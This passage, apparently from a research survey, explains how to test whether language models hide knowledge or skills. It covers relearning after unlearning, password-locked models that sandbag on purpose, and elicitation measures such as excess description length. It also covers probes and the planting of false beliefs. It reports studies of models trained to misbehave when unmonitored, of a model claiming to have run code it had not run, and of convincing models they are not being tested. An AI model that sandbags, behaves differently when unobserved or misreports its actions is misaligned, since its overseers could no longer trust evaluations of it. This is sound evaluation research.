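Correcting for chance makes a large difference here. Dividing the last score in each row by the original model's gives 41%, 55% and 45%, but subtracting 25% from both scores first gives 4%, 20% and 14%. The corrected figures for RMU are 64%, 91% and 91%. These aren't quite recovery rates, because the original model didn't get the retraining. The combined method lowered the score on a test of general knowledge only slightly, from 65.1% to between 63.8% and 64.7%.

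These results are much better, but they are weaker evidence of removal than they seem. Retraining on T reveals V by reversing changes that the two sets share, and MCU is designed to avoid shared changes. A model in which each fact was hidden separately would also pass, as Deeb and Roger warned. Xiao and colleagues haven't yet tested their method against jailbreaks.

Qian and colleagues' experiments show that a single version of the test can mislead. They split WMDP questions into three sets, A, B and C, and had Zephyr unlearn A first while keeping B and C, then A and B, and finally all three. When they retrained the model on questions from B, it scored only 31% on A, compared with 41% after ordinary RMU, so the facts in A seemed nearly gone. But when they retrained it on ordinary text about B instead, the score on A rose to 44%. The model may have learned some of those facts from the text,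 which is more likely than short questions to include facts from A. Giving the same text to a model that was never taught the facts in A would show how much of the increase came from new learning.

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports another promising defence, though its test did not keep the facts used for retraining separate from those in the questions. After retraining on 60 samples of the erased material, a model with ordinary unlearning scored 63% on WMDP's biology questions, while one with the new method scored 36%. The 63% could include facts learned from the samples. The 36% is more informative, since any such learning would have raised it, but retraining on only 60 samples is a light test.

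Researchers could also retrain models on V itself and measure how quickly they learn it. Deeb and Roger decided against measuring speed because they had no reliable baseline for how long a model without the facts would take. Filtered models could now provide one. If an unlearned model needed 50 steps to learn what a never-taught model learned in 1,000, it would probably have kept some of the information, although its general knowledge of the subject might also help. A slow model would be harder to interpret, because some defences slow all fine-tuning on a topic, whether or not the facts are still there.

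## Skills that appear after a little fine-tuning

Researchers can check whether unlearning removed a fact by retraining the model on other facts that don't help anyone guess it, then seeing whether the model can recall the missing one. This doesn't work for skills, because a model that practises on some algebra problems should improve at others too. If a model's score jumps after a little fine-tuning, it may have had the skill all along, or it may have just learned it.

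### Hiding a skill behind a password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, studied models whose skills they had hidden themselves, so they knew what the models could do. A password-locked model does a task well only when the prompt contains a particular password. The researchers made each one by fine-tuning a capable model to give good answers when the prompt contained the password and to imitate a much weaker model, mistakes included, when it didn't.

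A good score with the password proves that the model has the skill, provided the password doesn't supply it. Greenblatt and colleagues count a model as having a skill if some reasonable prompt brings it out, but they exclude prompts that effectively provide the skill. For example, a prompt for translating French words may tell the model to imitate a professional translator but may not include a French–English dictionary. A password contains no information about how to do the task, so it clearly meets this condition.

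The researchers can then try to restore the skill without the password and compare the result with the model's score when it is given the password. Someone evaluating an ordinary model has no such score to compare with.

They locked models with about 7 billion weights on four main tasks: writing code, solving competition mathematics problems, explaining bugs in code, and answering MMLU's multiple-choice exam questions. The weaker model was usually Pythia-1B, which has about a billion weights.

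### What a few demonstrations bring back

Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance on the three tasks with long answers, but MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that MMLU needed more because its answers are so short, which makes each example less informative and easier to memorise. The number of examples needed to bring out a skill therefore varies a lot between tasks, even when the skill is certainly present.

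The weaker models provide a rough control for whether one demonstration could have taught the locked model the skill. For mathematics, the researchers first fine-tuned Pythia-1B on good answers to a tenth of the problems, about 1,250 worked solutions, and it was still very bad at mathematics. If that many solutions didn't teach Pythia-1B the skill, one is unlikely to have taught it to the locked model. But Pythia-1B is much smaller, and larger models may learn faster. A 7-billion-weight model that had never learned mathematics would be a better control.

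Fine-tuning on the weaker model's poor answers slightly raised scores on two of the four tasks. A model can hardly learn to outperform the weaker model by training on its poor answers, so the fine-tuning probably just disrupted the lock, much as training on ordinary web pages undid unlearning.

Demonstrations from one subject also restored performance in others, even when each subject had its own password, but demonstrations from a subject that the locking hadn't covered didn't help much. Fine-tuning on weaker demonstrations from Llama 7B left the locked model better than Llama 7B but worse than it was with the password. An evaluator whose demonstrations are worse than the model's hidden ability may therefore underestimate that ability.

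If good demonstrations aren't available, researchers can use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful attempts. In one version, the model attempts 640 problems, trains on the best 64 answers, and repeats. This recovered most of the performance in writing code and explaining bugs when the locked model was imitating a reasonably good weaker model. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B and rarely got anything right. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, just over half of these rounds will contain no correct answer, so a failure of reinforcement learning is weak evidence that the model lacks the skill.

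A lock added by fine-tuning may be unusually easy to undo. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) describes models that nearly stopped writing stories with a twist after fine-tuning, but easily recovered the ability when fine-tuned in reverse. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore also trained small models that were locked from the start, on a toy task of applying arbitrary functions to numbers. Unlocking these models still didn't take many demonstrations, though it took two to four times as many as unlocking models locked by fine-tuning.

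Hidden skills that arise naturally could be harder to bring out than those in the locked models. The locked models had trained directly on good answers to the same task, so the skill was probably easy to recover. An ordinary model might have learned the parts of a skill separately and never combined them.

### Where prompting and steering failed

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) used password-locked models to compare fine-tuning with methods that leave the weights unchanged. They also built a tougher lock using circuit breaking, the technique that O'Brien and colleagues applied to biology. According to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), an ordinary lock trains the model to give different answers without the password, while circuit breaking also trains its internal representations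 to differ.

On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden skill from both kinds of model, but steering the activations didn't. On code-writing tasks, only fine-tuning worked against the tougher lock. Hofstätter and colleagues found that combining methods helped somewhat, but they recommend fine-tuning whenever possible. According to a summary of *The Elicitation Game*, prefilling and putting example answers in the prompt worked "okay".

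These rankings don't reliably hold for other models. Example answers in the prompt had no effect on the models Greenblatt and colleagues used, some of which they had trained to resist such prompts. Steering failed here but was among the best methods on the censored Qwen3-32B.

### When nobody has the password

A higher score after fine-tuning is not enough to show that a model had a hidden skill, because fine-tuning can also raise the scores of models without one. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found that training on one correct demonstration fully restored performance in every model in their study whose skills the researchers had hidden, but sometimes improved the other models too.

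Researchers have tried to distinguish skills that fine-tuning teaches from skills the model already had by measuring how much the model has to change before it can do the task. If the model already has the skill, a tiny adjustment should be enough, since it only has to elicit the skill.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) measures this by training only a few randomly chosen parameters (individual weights) and keeping the rest fixed. The outcome is the share of the performance gap recovered:

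gap recovered = (score after limited training − original score) / (score after full fine-tuning − original score)

Suppose a model scores 20%, and fine-tuning all its parameters raises its score to 80%. If training 100 parameters raises it to 50%, that recovers (50 − 20)/(80 − 20), or half, of the gap.

In the study, 10 to 100 parameters were enough to recover up to 50% of the gap, and thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. The relationship fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve across tasks, model families and model sizes. These parameter counts are upper bounds on what a task needs, because a better choice of parameters might recover as much with fewer.

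A hundred parameters can store very little information. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured storage by training models on random text, and found that full fine-tuning stores about 3.95 bits per parameter. At that rate, 100 parameters hold 395 bits, or about 50 characters of plain text. That is too little to teach a model algebra, so the model must already have had most of what it needed. The figure may not apply exactly to a few scattered parameters, but even at 16 bits each, 100 parameters would hold only 200 characters.

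The argument is weaker for the 95% result because ten thousand parameters could hold about 5,000 characters, enough for many shortcuts and common answers. OptiPrompt got correct answers from an untrained network by tuning fewer than ten thousand parameters.

Failing to improve a model by training only a few parameters doesn't show that it lacks the skill. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) reports that updates of less than a kilobyte often come close to full fine-tuning, but only with reinforcement learning on large models. Smaller models and other kinds of training did less well with so few parameters.

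To interpret a parameter-count curve, we need to know what it looks like for a model without the skill. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* describes its method as only a potential way to distinguish elicitation from teaching.

### Measuring what the examples taught

Another approach is to measure how much useful information a model takes from its training examples. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) defines such a measure, based on a way of sending data called prequential (or sequential) coding.

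Imagine that Alice has a set of questions with their answers, and Bob has only the questions. They have identical copies of a model and will train them in exactly the same way. Alice wants to send Bob the answers using as few bits as possible:

1. Both run the model on the next question, which gives a probability for every possible answer.
2. Alice sends the right answer in a code based on those probabilities. An answer with probability p takes −log<sub>2</sub> p bits, so one with a probability of 25% takes 2 bits and one with a probability of 50% takes 1.
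3. Both train their copies on that answer, so the copies stay identical, and they move on to the next question.

The more probability the model assigns to an answer, the fewer bits it takes to send. But some of the bits may be due to unpredictability that no amount of training would remove. If the answers are coin flips, for example, Alice needs 10 bits to send ten of them, and the trained model is no better at predicting the eleventh.

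Excess description length, or EDL, leaves out the part of the cost that remains after training:

EDL = Σ −log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>i</sub> − n × L

Here p<sub>i</sub> is the probability that the model gives the right answer to question i just before training on it, n is the number of training questions, and L is the average number of bits needed to encode the answer to a new question after training. For the coin flips, EDL is 10 − 10 × 1 = 0, because the model learned nothing that helps it predict new flips.

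Now suppose that two models start by guessing on four-option questions, and that both finish by giving the right answer to new questions a probability of 84%, which costs 0.25 bits. The figures are invented:

| Training question | Model A: probability of right answer | Model A: cost in bits | Model B: probability of right answer | Model B: cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 2 | 25% | 2 |
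| 2 | 50% | 1 | 25% | 2 |
| 3 | 84% | 0.25 | 25% | 2 |
| 4 | 84% | 0.25 | 35% | 1.5 |
| 5 | 84% | 0.25 | 50% | 1 |
| 6 | 84% | 0.25 | 71% | 0.5 |
| Total | | 4 | | 9 |

The final model would need 6 × 0.25 = 1.5 bits for six new answers, so EDL is 2.5 bits for Model A and 7.5 bits for Model B. Tests before and after training would show the same improvement in both models, but Model A needed a third as much information to improve that much, as we would expect if it already had the skill.

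A single example can be enough if the model only has to learn what kind of answer to give. "What is 2 + 2?" could call for "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and one demonstration shows which is wanted. In another of Donoway and colleagues' illustrations, a learner chooses between eight rules. If each rule predicts a different answer, one example identifies the right rule and removes log<sub>2</sub> 8, or 3, bits of uncertainty.

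EDL depends on how the researchers train the model. A lower learning rate can make the same model improve more slowly and so raise its EDL. Model A's 2.5 bits therefore partly reflect its training, and comparing them with Model B's result makes sense only if both models were trained the same way. EDL also measures only how much better the model predicts answers, and a model can improve its predictions by learning a shortcut.

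### How the curves differ

A single EDL figure is hard to interpret, so researchers train copies of a model on datasets of different sizes and plot the EDL per example against dataset size. When training elicits a skill, EDL per example falls from the start, because most of the improvement comes from the first few examples. When training teaches a skill, EDL per example rises at first and falls later.

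Donoway and colleagues explain the rise with a simplified task made up of separate concepts. Suppose there are 100 concepts, each example covers one at random, and knowing a concept saves one bit whenever it comes up. Their formula gives about 0.05 bits per example for a dataset of 10 examples, 0.30 for 179, and 0.10 for 1,000. After 10 examples, the model has seen so few concepts that it still fails most new questions. By 179 it has seen over 80% of the concepts, and later examples mostly cover concepts it already knows.

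*Bits That Count* (2026) tests the distinction between eliciting a skill a model already has and teaching it a new one, using arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Elicitation needed orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach similar performance. In many cases of elicitation, a few bits from a single example were enough for a model to reach a large share of its maximum performance.

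Donoway and colleagues preview results from companion experiments on Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion weights, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B. When they shuffled the answers, EDL fell to nearly zero, so EDL wasn't just measuring the amount of training.

The strongest evidence comes from changing what a model knows before the test. Donoway and colleagues taught models multiplication written with operator symbols, then trained them on a related target task. With this preparation, the target task's curve changed from a teaching curve to an elicitation curve, and the amount of information needed fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. Because the researchers knew what they had changed, they did not have to label the task "elicited" simply because the models learned it quickly, which would have been circular.

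Donoway and colleagues also divide EDL by the number of trained parameters. For elicitation, training a limited set of parameters performs well below full fine-tuning above roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter. For teaching, this happens above about 1 bit per parameter. That is not far below the 3.95 bits a parameter can store, so in teaching the parameters may be nearing their capacity. In elicitation, performance suffers when the parameters are using very little of their capacity, so something else must be limiting it. They leave the reason for these thresholds as an open question.

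### Medical terms that a model half knew

Researchers can also test how quickly a model learns single facts. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 800 terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a catalogue of medical signs and symptoms. Each term has a code, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. The codes look arbitrary, so a model is unlikely to work one out from the term's meaning.

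Before fine-tuning, the researchers asked the model for each term's code 50 times at a temperature of 1. They counted the model as having latent knowledge of a term if at least one reply was right. They then trained it for 20 epochs (passes through the data) and tested it after each one.

| | Latent knowledge | No latent knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn a term | 2.9 epochs | 11.4 epochs |
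| Terms learned by epoch 20 | 98.4% | 69.7% |
| Fastest rate of learning | 21.1% of terms per epoch | 9.7% of terms per epoch |

The model learned terms faster when it had stronger latent knowledge of them. Terms that it had got right in at least 10% of the replies took an average of 1.0 epochs to learn, compared with 3.4 for the other terms with latent knowledge.

Random guessing spread evenly across the catalogue would explain little of this. The catalogue has 18,961 entries, so 50 such guesses would include the right code for only about two of the 800 terms. But a model probably guesses the codes it has seen most often, and will sometimes be right by accident. Researchers could measure this by checking how often the 50 replies about one term contain the code of an unrelated but equally common term.

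Popularity could also affect learning speed directly. To allow for this, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi used a statistical model to estimate how likely the language model was to learn a term in each epoch if it hadn't already. Latent knowledge multiplied this rate by about 2.7. Each standard deviation increase in the number of diseases linked to a term in a curated database multiplied it by 2.4. The researchers call latent knowledge the strongest predictor, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. A term one standard deviation above the average for disease links would have nearly six times the rate of a term one standard deviation below it.

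Fast learning of a particular term is much weaker evidence of latent knowledge than the averages suggest. The percentages imply that the model had latent knowledge of only about 60 of the 800 terms. Around epoch 4, it was learning about 70 terms per epoch from the much larger group without latent knowledge and at most 13 from the group with it, so more than 80% of the terms it learned then had shown no latent knowledge. Some of these may have been misclassified, because a code that the model gives 1% of the time has a 61% chance of not appearing in 50 replies.

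The study also included 379 terms from a catalogue of gene functions. The model initially got these terms wrong, and the researchers left them out of training. While training on 400 other terms, the model gave the correct code for 5.8% of the omitted terms after at least one epoch. It was more likely to do so for terms it had latent knowledge of. As with retraining after unlearning, it is hard to see how training could have taught the model these codes, unless they follow a pattern. But each term had 20 chances to count as a success, so some successes may be luck.

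### Tasks that any model would learn quickly

A model can learn some tasks from scratch with only a few examples, especially if it can succeed with a shortcut, such as always answering "midfielder" or choosing the longest option.

The shape of the EDL curve may not reveal this. In the simplified task with separate concepts, EDL per example peaks when the number of examples is about 1.8 times the number of concepts. The peak comes at around 179 examples for a task with 100 concepts, but at about four for a task with only two. A researcher whose smallest dataset has ten examples will see only the falling part of the curve for the two-concept task, so teaching that easy task will look like elicitation.

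As with unlearning, the best check is to use the same examples to fine-tune a model that never learned the material, such as one of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models. An untrained network is a poor choice because it can't read the questions and will learn any task slowly.

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) show that matched controls can work well, though they study habits rather than skills. They trained five models to misbehave, for instance by leaving out obvious dangers, when the prompt indicated that nobody would review the replies. They also trained five matched controls without this habit. They couldn't tell the two groups apart using ten kinds of prompt and prefilled reply. They then fine-tuned 5% of each model's parameters on blatant examples of the bad behaviour, and every model with the hidden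 habit learned it faster than its control. When they trained too many parameters, the controls caught up, and when they trained too few, neither model learned anything.

If no matched model is available, researchers can train the same model on different behaviours. A large-scale search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code that it hadn't, but none that made it lash out or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues trained a small set of added weights on all three behaviours. Training only 5% of these weights produced 64% as much fabrication as training all of them, but neither of the other two behaviours.

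This second kind of control works only if the behaviours are about equally hard to learn. One of the five hidden habits was laziness, which meant completing only part of a list. All five models struggled to learn it, including the one that already had it. Another model, Gemma 3 27B, learned to answer in Greek more slowly than it learned to express distress. This is little evidence that it didn't know Greek, because it may just have had less of a tendency to use it when the question was in English.

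### Learning the format of the answer

A model may also fail a test because it hasn't learned the required answer format. Suppose a model answers four-option questions with a paragraph, but the marking program accepts only a letter, so the model scores 0%. A few demonstrations teach it to reply with a letter, and it scores 25% by guessing. If full fine-tuning raises the score to 45%, the demonstrations have recovered 25/45, or 56%, of the performance gap, even though the model has shown no knowledge of the subject.

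A model could instead have been giving the right answers in the paragraphs it wrote before fine-tuning. The skill would then be real but not hidden, since anyone who read those paragraphs could have seen it.

Format can also distort an EDL curve. The model usually learns the format easily, so the first examples improve its predictions a lot and the next ones much less. The curve for a skill that the model is learning from scratch can therefore fall at first, as it would in elicitation. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the reply that contains the answer, or teaching the model the format beforehand.

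Researchers can also train a copy of the model on demonstrations with the answers shuffled between questions. The copy can learn the format and how common each answer is, but not how to solve the questions. If it improves as much as a model trained on the correct answers, the demonstrations can't have taught the skill. Any score above what the format and the common answers can explain then suggests that the model already had the skill. Greenblatt and colleagues' result with poor answers is an example of this kind of training bringing out a skill.

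### Skills that are close to others

The multiplication experiment is good evidence that prior knowledge speeds up learning, but it also shows why fast learning doesn't establish that a model already had a particular skill. Preparing models with something related to the target task was enough to change a teaching curve into an elicitation curve. Similarly, a Spanish speaker will learn Portuguese quickly even if they have never spoken it before.

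To address this, the control needs to have the related skills but not the one in question. For a test of knowledge about dangerous viruses, that means a model with a good knowledge of ordinary biology. The invented scores below show what the different controls could reveal after ten demonstrations on four-option questions:

| Model | Demonstrations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected model | None | 10% |
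| Suspected model | Answers shuffled | 25% |
| Model that never learned biology | Correct | 40% |
| Model that learned only ordinary biology | Correct | 60% |
| Suspected model | Correct | 70% |

A control model with only ordinary biology knowledge reaches 60%, so most of the rise from 10% to 70% can be explained without hidden knowledge about viruses. Without the controls, the whole rise would look like strong evidence of that knowledge. The remaining ten points might reflect specific knowledge about viruses, if they are larger than the usual variation between models.

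How much this matters depends on the claim. If someone says that a company trained its model on restricted documents about viruses, transfer from ordinary biology could also explain the model's performance. This matters less to an evaluator who wants to know how easily somebody could misuse the model, because anyone with the same ten demonstrations and the ability to fine-tune the model could get it to 70%.

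## Evidence from inside the model: unspoken facts and planted false beliefs

The evidence in the earlier cases came from the text models write or the probability they assign to a given text. Anyone who has a model's weights can also read its activations, the numbers each layer computes while the model processes a text. Activations may reveal a fact that no prompt brings out. But reading them usually requires a second trained system, which can supply the answer itself, as optimised prompts did with BERT.

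### How a probe can learn the answer

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a text from a model's activations. To build one, researchers run the model on examples that they have labelled, such as true and false statements, and record the activations h<sub>1</sub> to h<sub>d</sub> at one layer. They then train the probe to predict the labels. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

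score = w<sub>1</sub>h<sub>1</sub> + … + w<sub>d</sub>h<sub>d</sub> + b

and answers "true" if the score is positive. Training sets the numbers w and b, while the model's own weights stay fixed.

Activations carry a lot of information about which words the model has just read, so a flexible enough probe can use them to learn tasks that the model knows nothing about. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured how much this matters with probes that used the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech.

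As a control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label. "Dog" might count as an adverb in every sentence, for example. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. They then calculated

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the random labels

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
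| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes did equally well on the real labels, but the larger network did almost as well on the random labels, so its 97.3% is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may only mean that it is easier to tell from that layer which word the model is reading.

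As the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, low selectivity means that we can't tell whether the probe used a shortcut. It doesn't show that the model lacks the property. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on random labels always comes from the probe itself. Its prompt-based method got 74.5% of the random labels right, which made it look like the least selective method, but another experiment in the paper suggested otherwise.

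A control also has to account for the shortcut a probe is likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will help it solve a task when researchers insert them into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels among states from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

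### Right answers that never come out

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used probes to look for facts that models have learned but don't state. They measure knowledge of a fact by how well some score separates right answers from wrong ones:

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

The score can be external, using only the model's output probabilities, or internal, with access to its activations. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score ranks answers better than every external score does.

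One of their questions was which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The table shows how three scores ranked the answers for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google:

| Answer | Right? | Probability of generating it | Probability of calling it true | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
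| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The researchers asked about 1,700 such questions, such as who a person's spouse is, which company makes a product, which label a musician records for and who wrote a book. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, sampled 1,000 answers to each question, and had another model grade the answers. They trained the linear probe on separate questions, mostly ones the model could answer.

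The probe ranked answers better than any external score for every model and every type of question. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the best external score, for example 0.7 compared with 0.5. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. The researchers then added the right answer to the list. In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked this answer above every wrong one, though the model had never produced it. Gekhman and colleagues call this perfect knowledge, but only the ranking is perfect. In the Volvo example, the probe gave every answer less than a 50% chance of being right and put "Volvo" barely ahead of "BMW Group".

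Some of the 9% may also reflect what the probe learned in training rather than what the model knows. The probe could have learned that certain record labels are common, or that right answers tend to be names in their standard form. Gekhman and colleagues reduced the first risk by choosing facts that are hard to guess. A researcher could test for both directly by adding a wrong answer that the model had also never produced, such as another musician's label from the same database, and counting how often the probe ranks it first. If that happened in 1% of questions, most of the 9% would reflect the model's knowledge.

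### Silence and ignorance

A fact can be in the weights even if 1,000 attempts don't bring it out, like the passages that Llama had memorised but would practically never produce. A model that never gives the right answer is less likely to know it, but the probability is still well above zero. When at least one of the 1,000 answers was right, the probe's top choice was right just over half the time. When none was, the probe ranked the added correct answer first about one time in six.

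An evaluator who gets no answer should also have the model judge candidate answers. Of the three external scores, the probability that the model would call an answer true performed best in every setting. This score needs no probe, so there is no second system that could learn the facts. The right answer has to appear among plausible wrong ones, preferably ones that a model without the knowledge would be just as likely to choose. Otherwise a model can pick the right answer without knowing it, for example by choosing the longest option, which helped in the weapons test.

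A model may fail to produce an answer that it can recognise. When Gekhman and colleagues had the probe choose among the 1,000 answers, accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%, but it would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been among them.

### Criteria for a belief

A language model can rank an answer first without believing it. Economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but a model can't collect winnings and may not be motivated by them. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore propose looking for an internal representation of truth, which would mark statements as true or false and influence what the model writes. They reject some critics' argument that a system trained to predict text can't have beliefs, because the goal of a process doesn't determine how the process achieves it. For example, evolution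 selected people for reproducing, and they came to track the truth in some areas.

They give four criteria, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the representation mostly marks statements correctly on subjects where we expect the model to know the truth.
- Coherence: it gives consistent results for negated, combined and reworded statements.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading it works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
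- Use: the model relies on it when deciding what to write.

Accuracy alone isn't enough to show that a probe detects truth, because other properties, such as being easy to verify online, often coincide with truth. In earlier work, Levinstein and Herrmann tested a probe that was over 80% accurate on common facts. Its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when they added negated sentences, so it had probably learned something other than truth. Coherence alone isn't enough either, since "most Westerners believe this" is also a fairly coherent property.

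To test whether a model uses a representation, researchers have to change it and see what happens, because a probe that only reads activations can't show this. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If researchers push its internal representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and the model then recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably using that representation.

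### Planting false facts

Researchers can study beliefs more easily if they plant them, because the original model then serves as a control. Safety researchers would also like to be able to use planted beliefs to convince a model that it isn't being tested, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only for the test.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, planted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time. Some were plausible, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025. Others were absurd, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. They compared three methods:

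1. Prompting. Another model wrote 20 persuasive prompts for each fact, and the researchers used the most effective one.
2. Mechanistic editing. A program changed the weights directly to replace one short claim with another.
3. Synthetic document fine-tuning. They trained the model on 40,000 generated articles, textbook passages and other documents from a world in which the fact was true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

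One false fact was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To see whether a model would use it, the researchers asked for code for a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial kitchen, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. They then challenged the belief by telling the model that someone had just trained it on something false, asking it to find errors in a text that assumed the false fact, and having another model argue against the belief for four turns.

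| Test | Prompting | Mechanistic editing | Synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the fact in related tasks | Usually, except for absurd facts | Rarely | Usually, except for absurd facts |
| Keeps to it when challenged | Often not | Often not | Usually, except for some absurd facts |
| Ordinary truth probe classes it as true | Usually | Less often | Usually |
| Probe trained to expose planted facts | Finds most | Finds most | Misses the most plausible |

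The challenges separated prompted beliefs from trained ones, which the ordinary truth probe couldn't do. A probe may therefore class a statement as true when the model is only following its prompt.

Slocum and colleagues planted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, and used another 20 facts they hadn't planted. They trained the stricter probe, which was linear, to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 subjects at a time and tested it on the one left out. Because some of the planted facts were true, the probe couldn't succeed just by recognising anything that came from synthetic documents. It still labelled as true all the false facts about events after the model's training and three of the five about earlier events.

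Even when the probe found a planted fact, the model may still have believed it. The false documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and the researchers suspect the probe picked up on this.

Agreement with a planted fact is also weak evidence if the original model would have agreed anyway. The researchers had chosen surprising true events from after the model's training. The false versions, in which the events didn't happen, therefore often seemed more likely, and the original model already leaned towards many of them.

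The challenges need a control, because the prompt "You were just finetuned on something false" is leading and might reasonably make a model doubt even a real belief. Challenging ordinary true facts in the same way would show how often the model abandons those. If it abandoned true and planted facts equally often, abandoning a planted fact would not be evidence that the belief was shallow.

Longer reasoning made little difference. When a Qwen model with planted facts could write up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning, it sometimes mentioned that 350°F was the common advice and then settled on 450°F anyway.

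The trained beliefs do well but not perfectly by Herrmann and Levinstein's standards. They influence many kinds of task, which is part of what the use standard requires. But the experiments didn't change the representation that the truth probes read, so they don't show that the model relied on it. Coherence is weaker for the absurd facts. The model that had learned the inverse cube law applied it to physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text. The accuracy standard can't apply directly to a false belief, so the researchers trained the truth probe on ordinary facts before testing it on the planted ones, which is the order Herrmann and Levinstein recommend.

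### Beliefs supplied in the prompt

Planting false beliefs with synthetic documents requires a new round of training for every fact. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model to believe any fact placed between two special markers in its prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about up to 10,000 false facts, with the relevant fact between the markers before each document, and tested it on facts that were not in its training data.

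A reply counted as belief only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt. On simple questions, the original model did this 9% of the time. That rose to 65% after training with 100 facts and 86% with 10,000. On some harder tasks that required reasoning from the fact, the new model came close to models trained on that fact alone, but it abandoned the fact more easily when a user disputed it.

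The model had never trained on the tested facts, so they weren't in its weights. The weights did contain a tendency to treat marked claims as known. A model can therefore pass several tests of belief even when the prompt supplied the content. Anyone who wants to know what a company trained its model on has to distinguish content in the weights from content in the prompt.

Sutradhar and Roger also used a Jacobian lens, which translates the activations of a middle layer into the words they make more likely. They counted how often words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the lens's output while the models processed text that relied on the planted fact. In the original model, these words appeared much more often with a false fact than without one, but in the new model they appeared about as rarely as for a true fact.

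Failing to find such words is weaker evidence than finding them. The researchers fitted the lens to the original model, and training might have changed how the new model represents falsehood, so the lens could miss these words. Two results make this less likely to be the whole explanation. Models trained on one false fact still showed the words for other false facts, and the new model showed more of them when the same false statements appeared outside the markers.

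The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on the fact without mentioning the prompt. This raised some of its belief scores to the level of models trained on the individual facts. The researchers acknowledge that these scores are harder to trust, because not mentioning the prompt was part of how they measured belief. The model may have learned to hide its reliance on the prompt without coming to believe the fact.

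One clear advantage of the new method was that its model kept most of its ability to tell real things from invented ones, while models trained on a single false fact became worse at this.

### When a second model describes the activations

A probe detects only what researchers trained it to detect. Some newer methods instead feed one model's activations into a second model, which describes them in ordinary language. But the second model has also learned a great deal about the world. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether its descriptions come from the activations or from its own knowledge.

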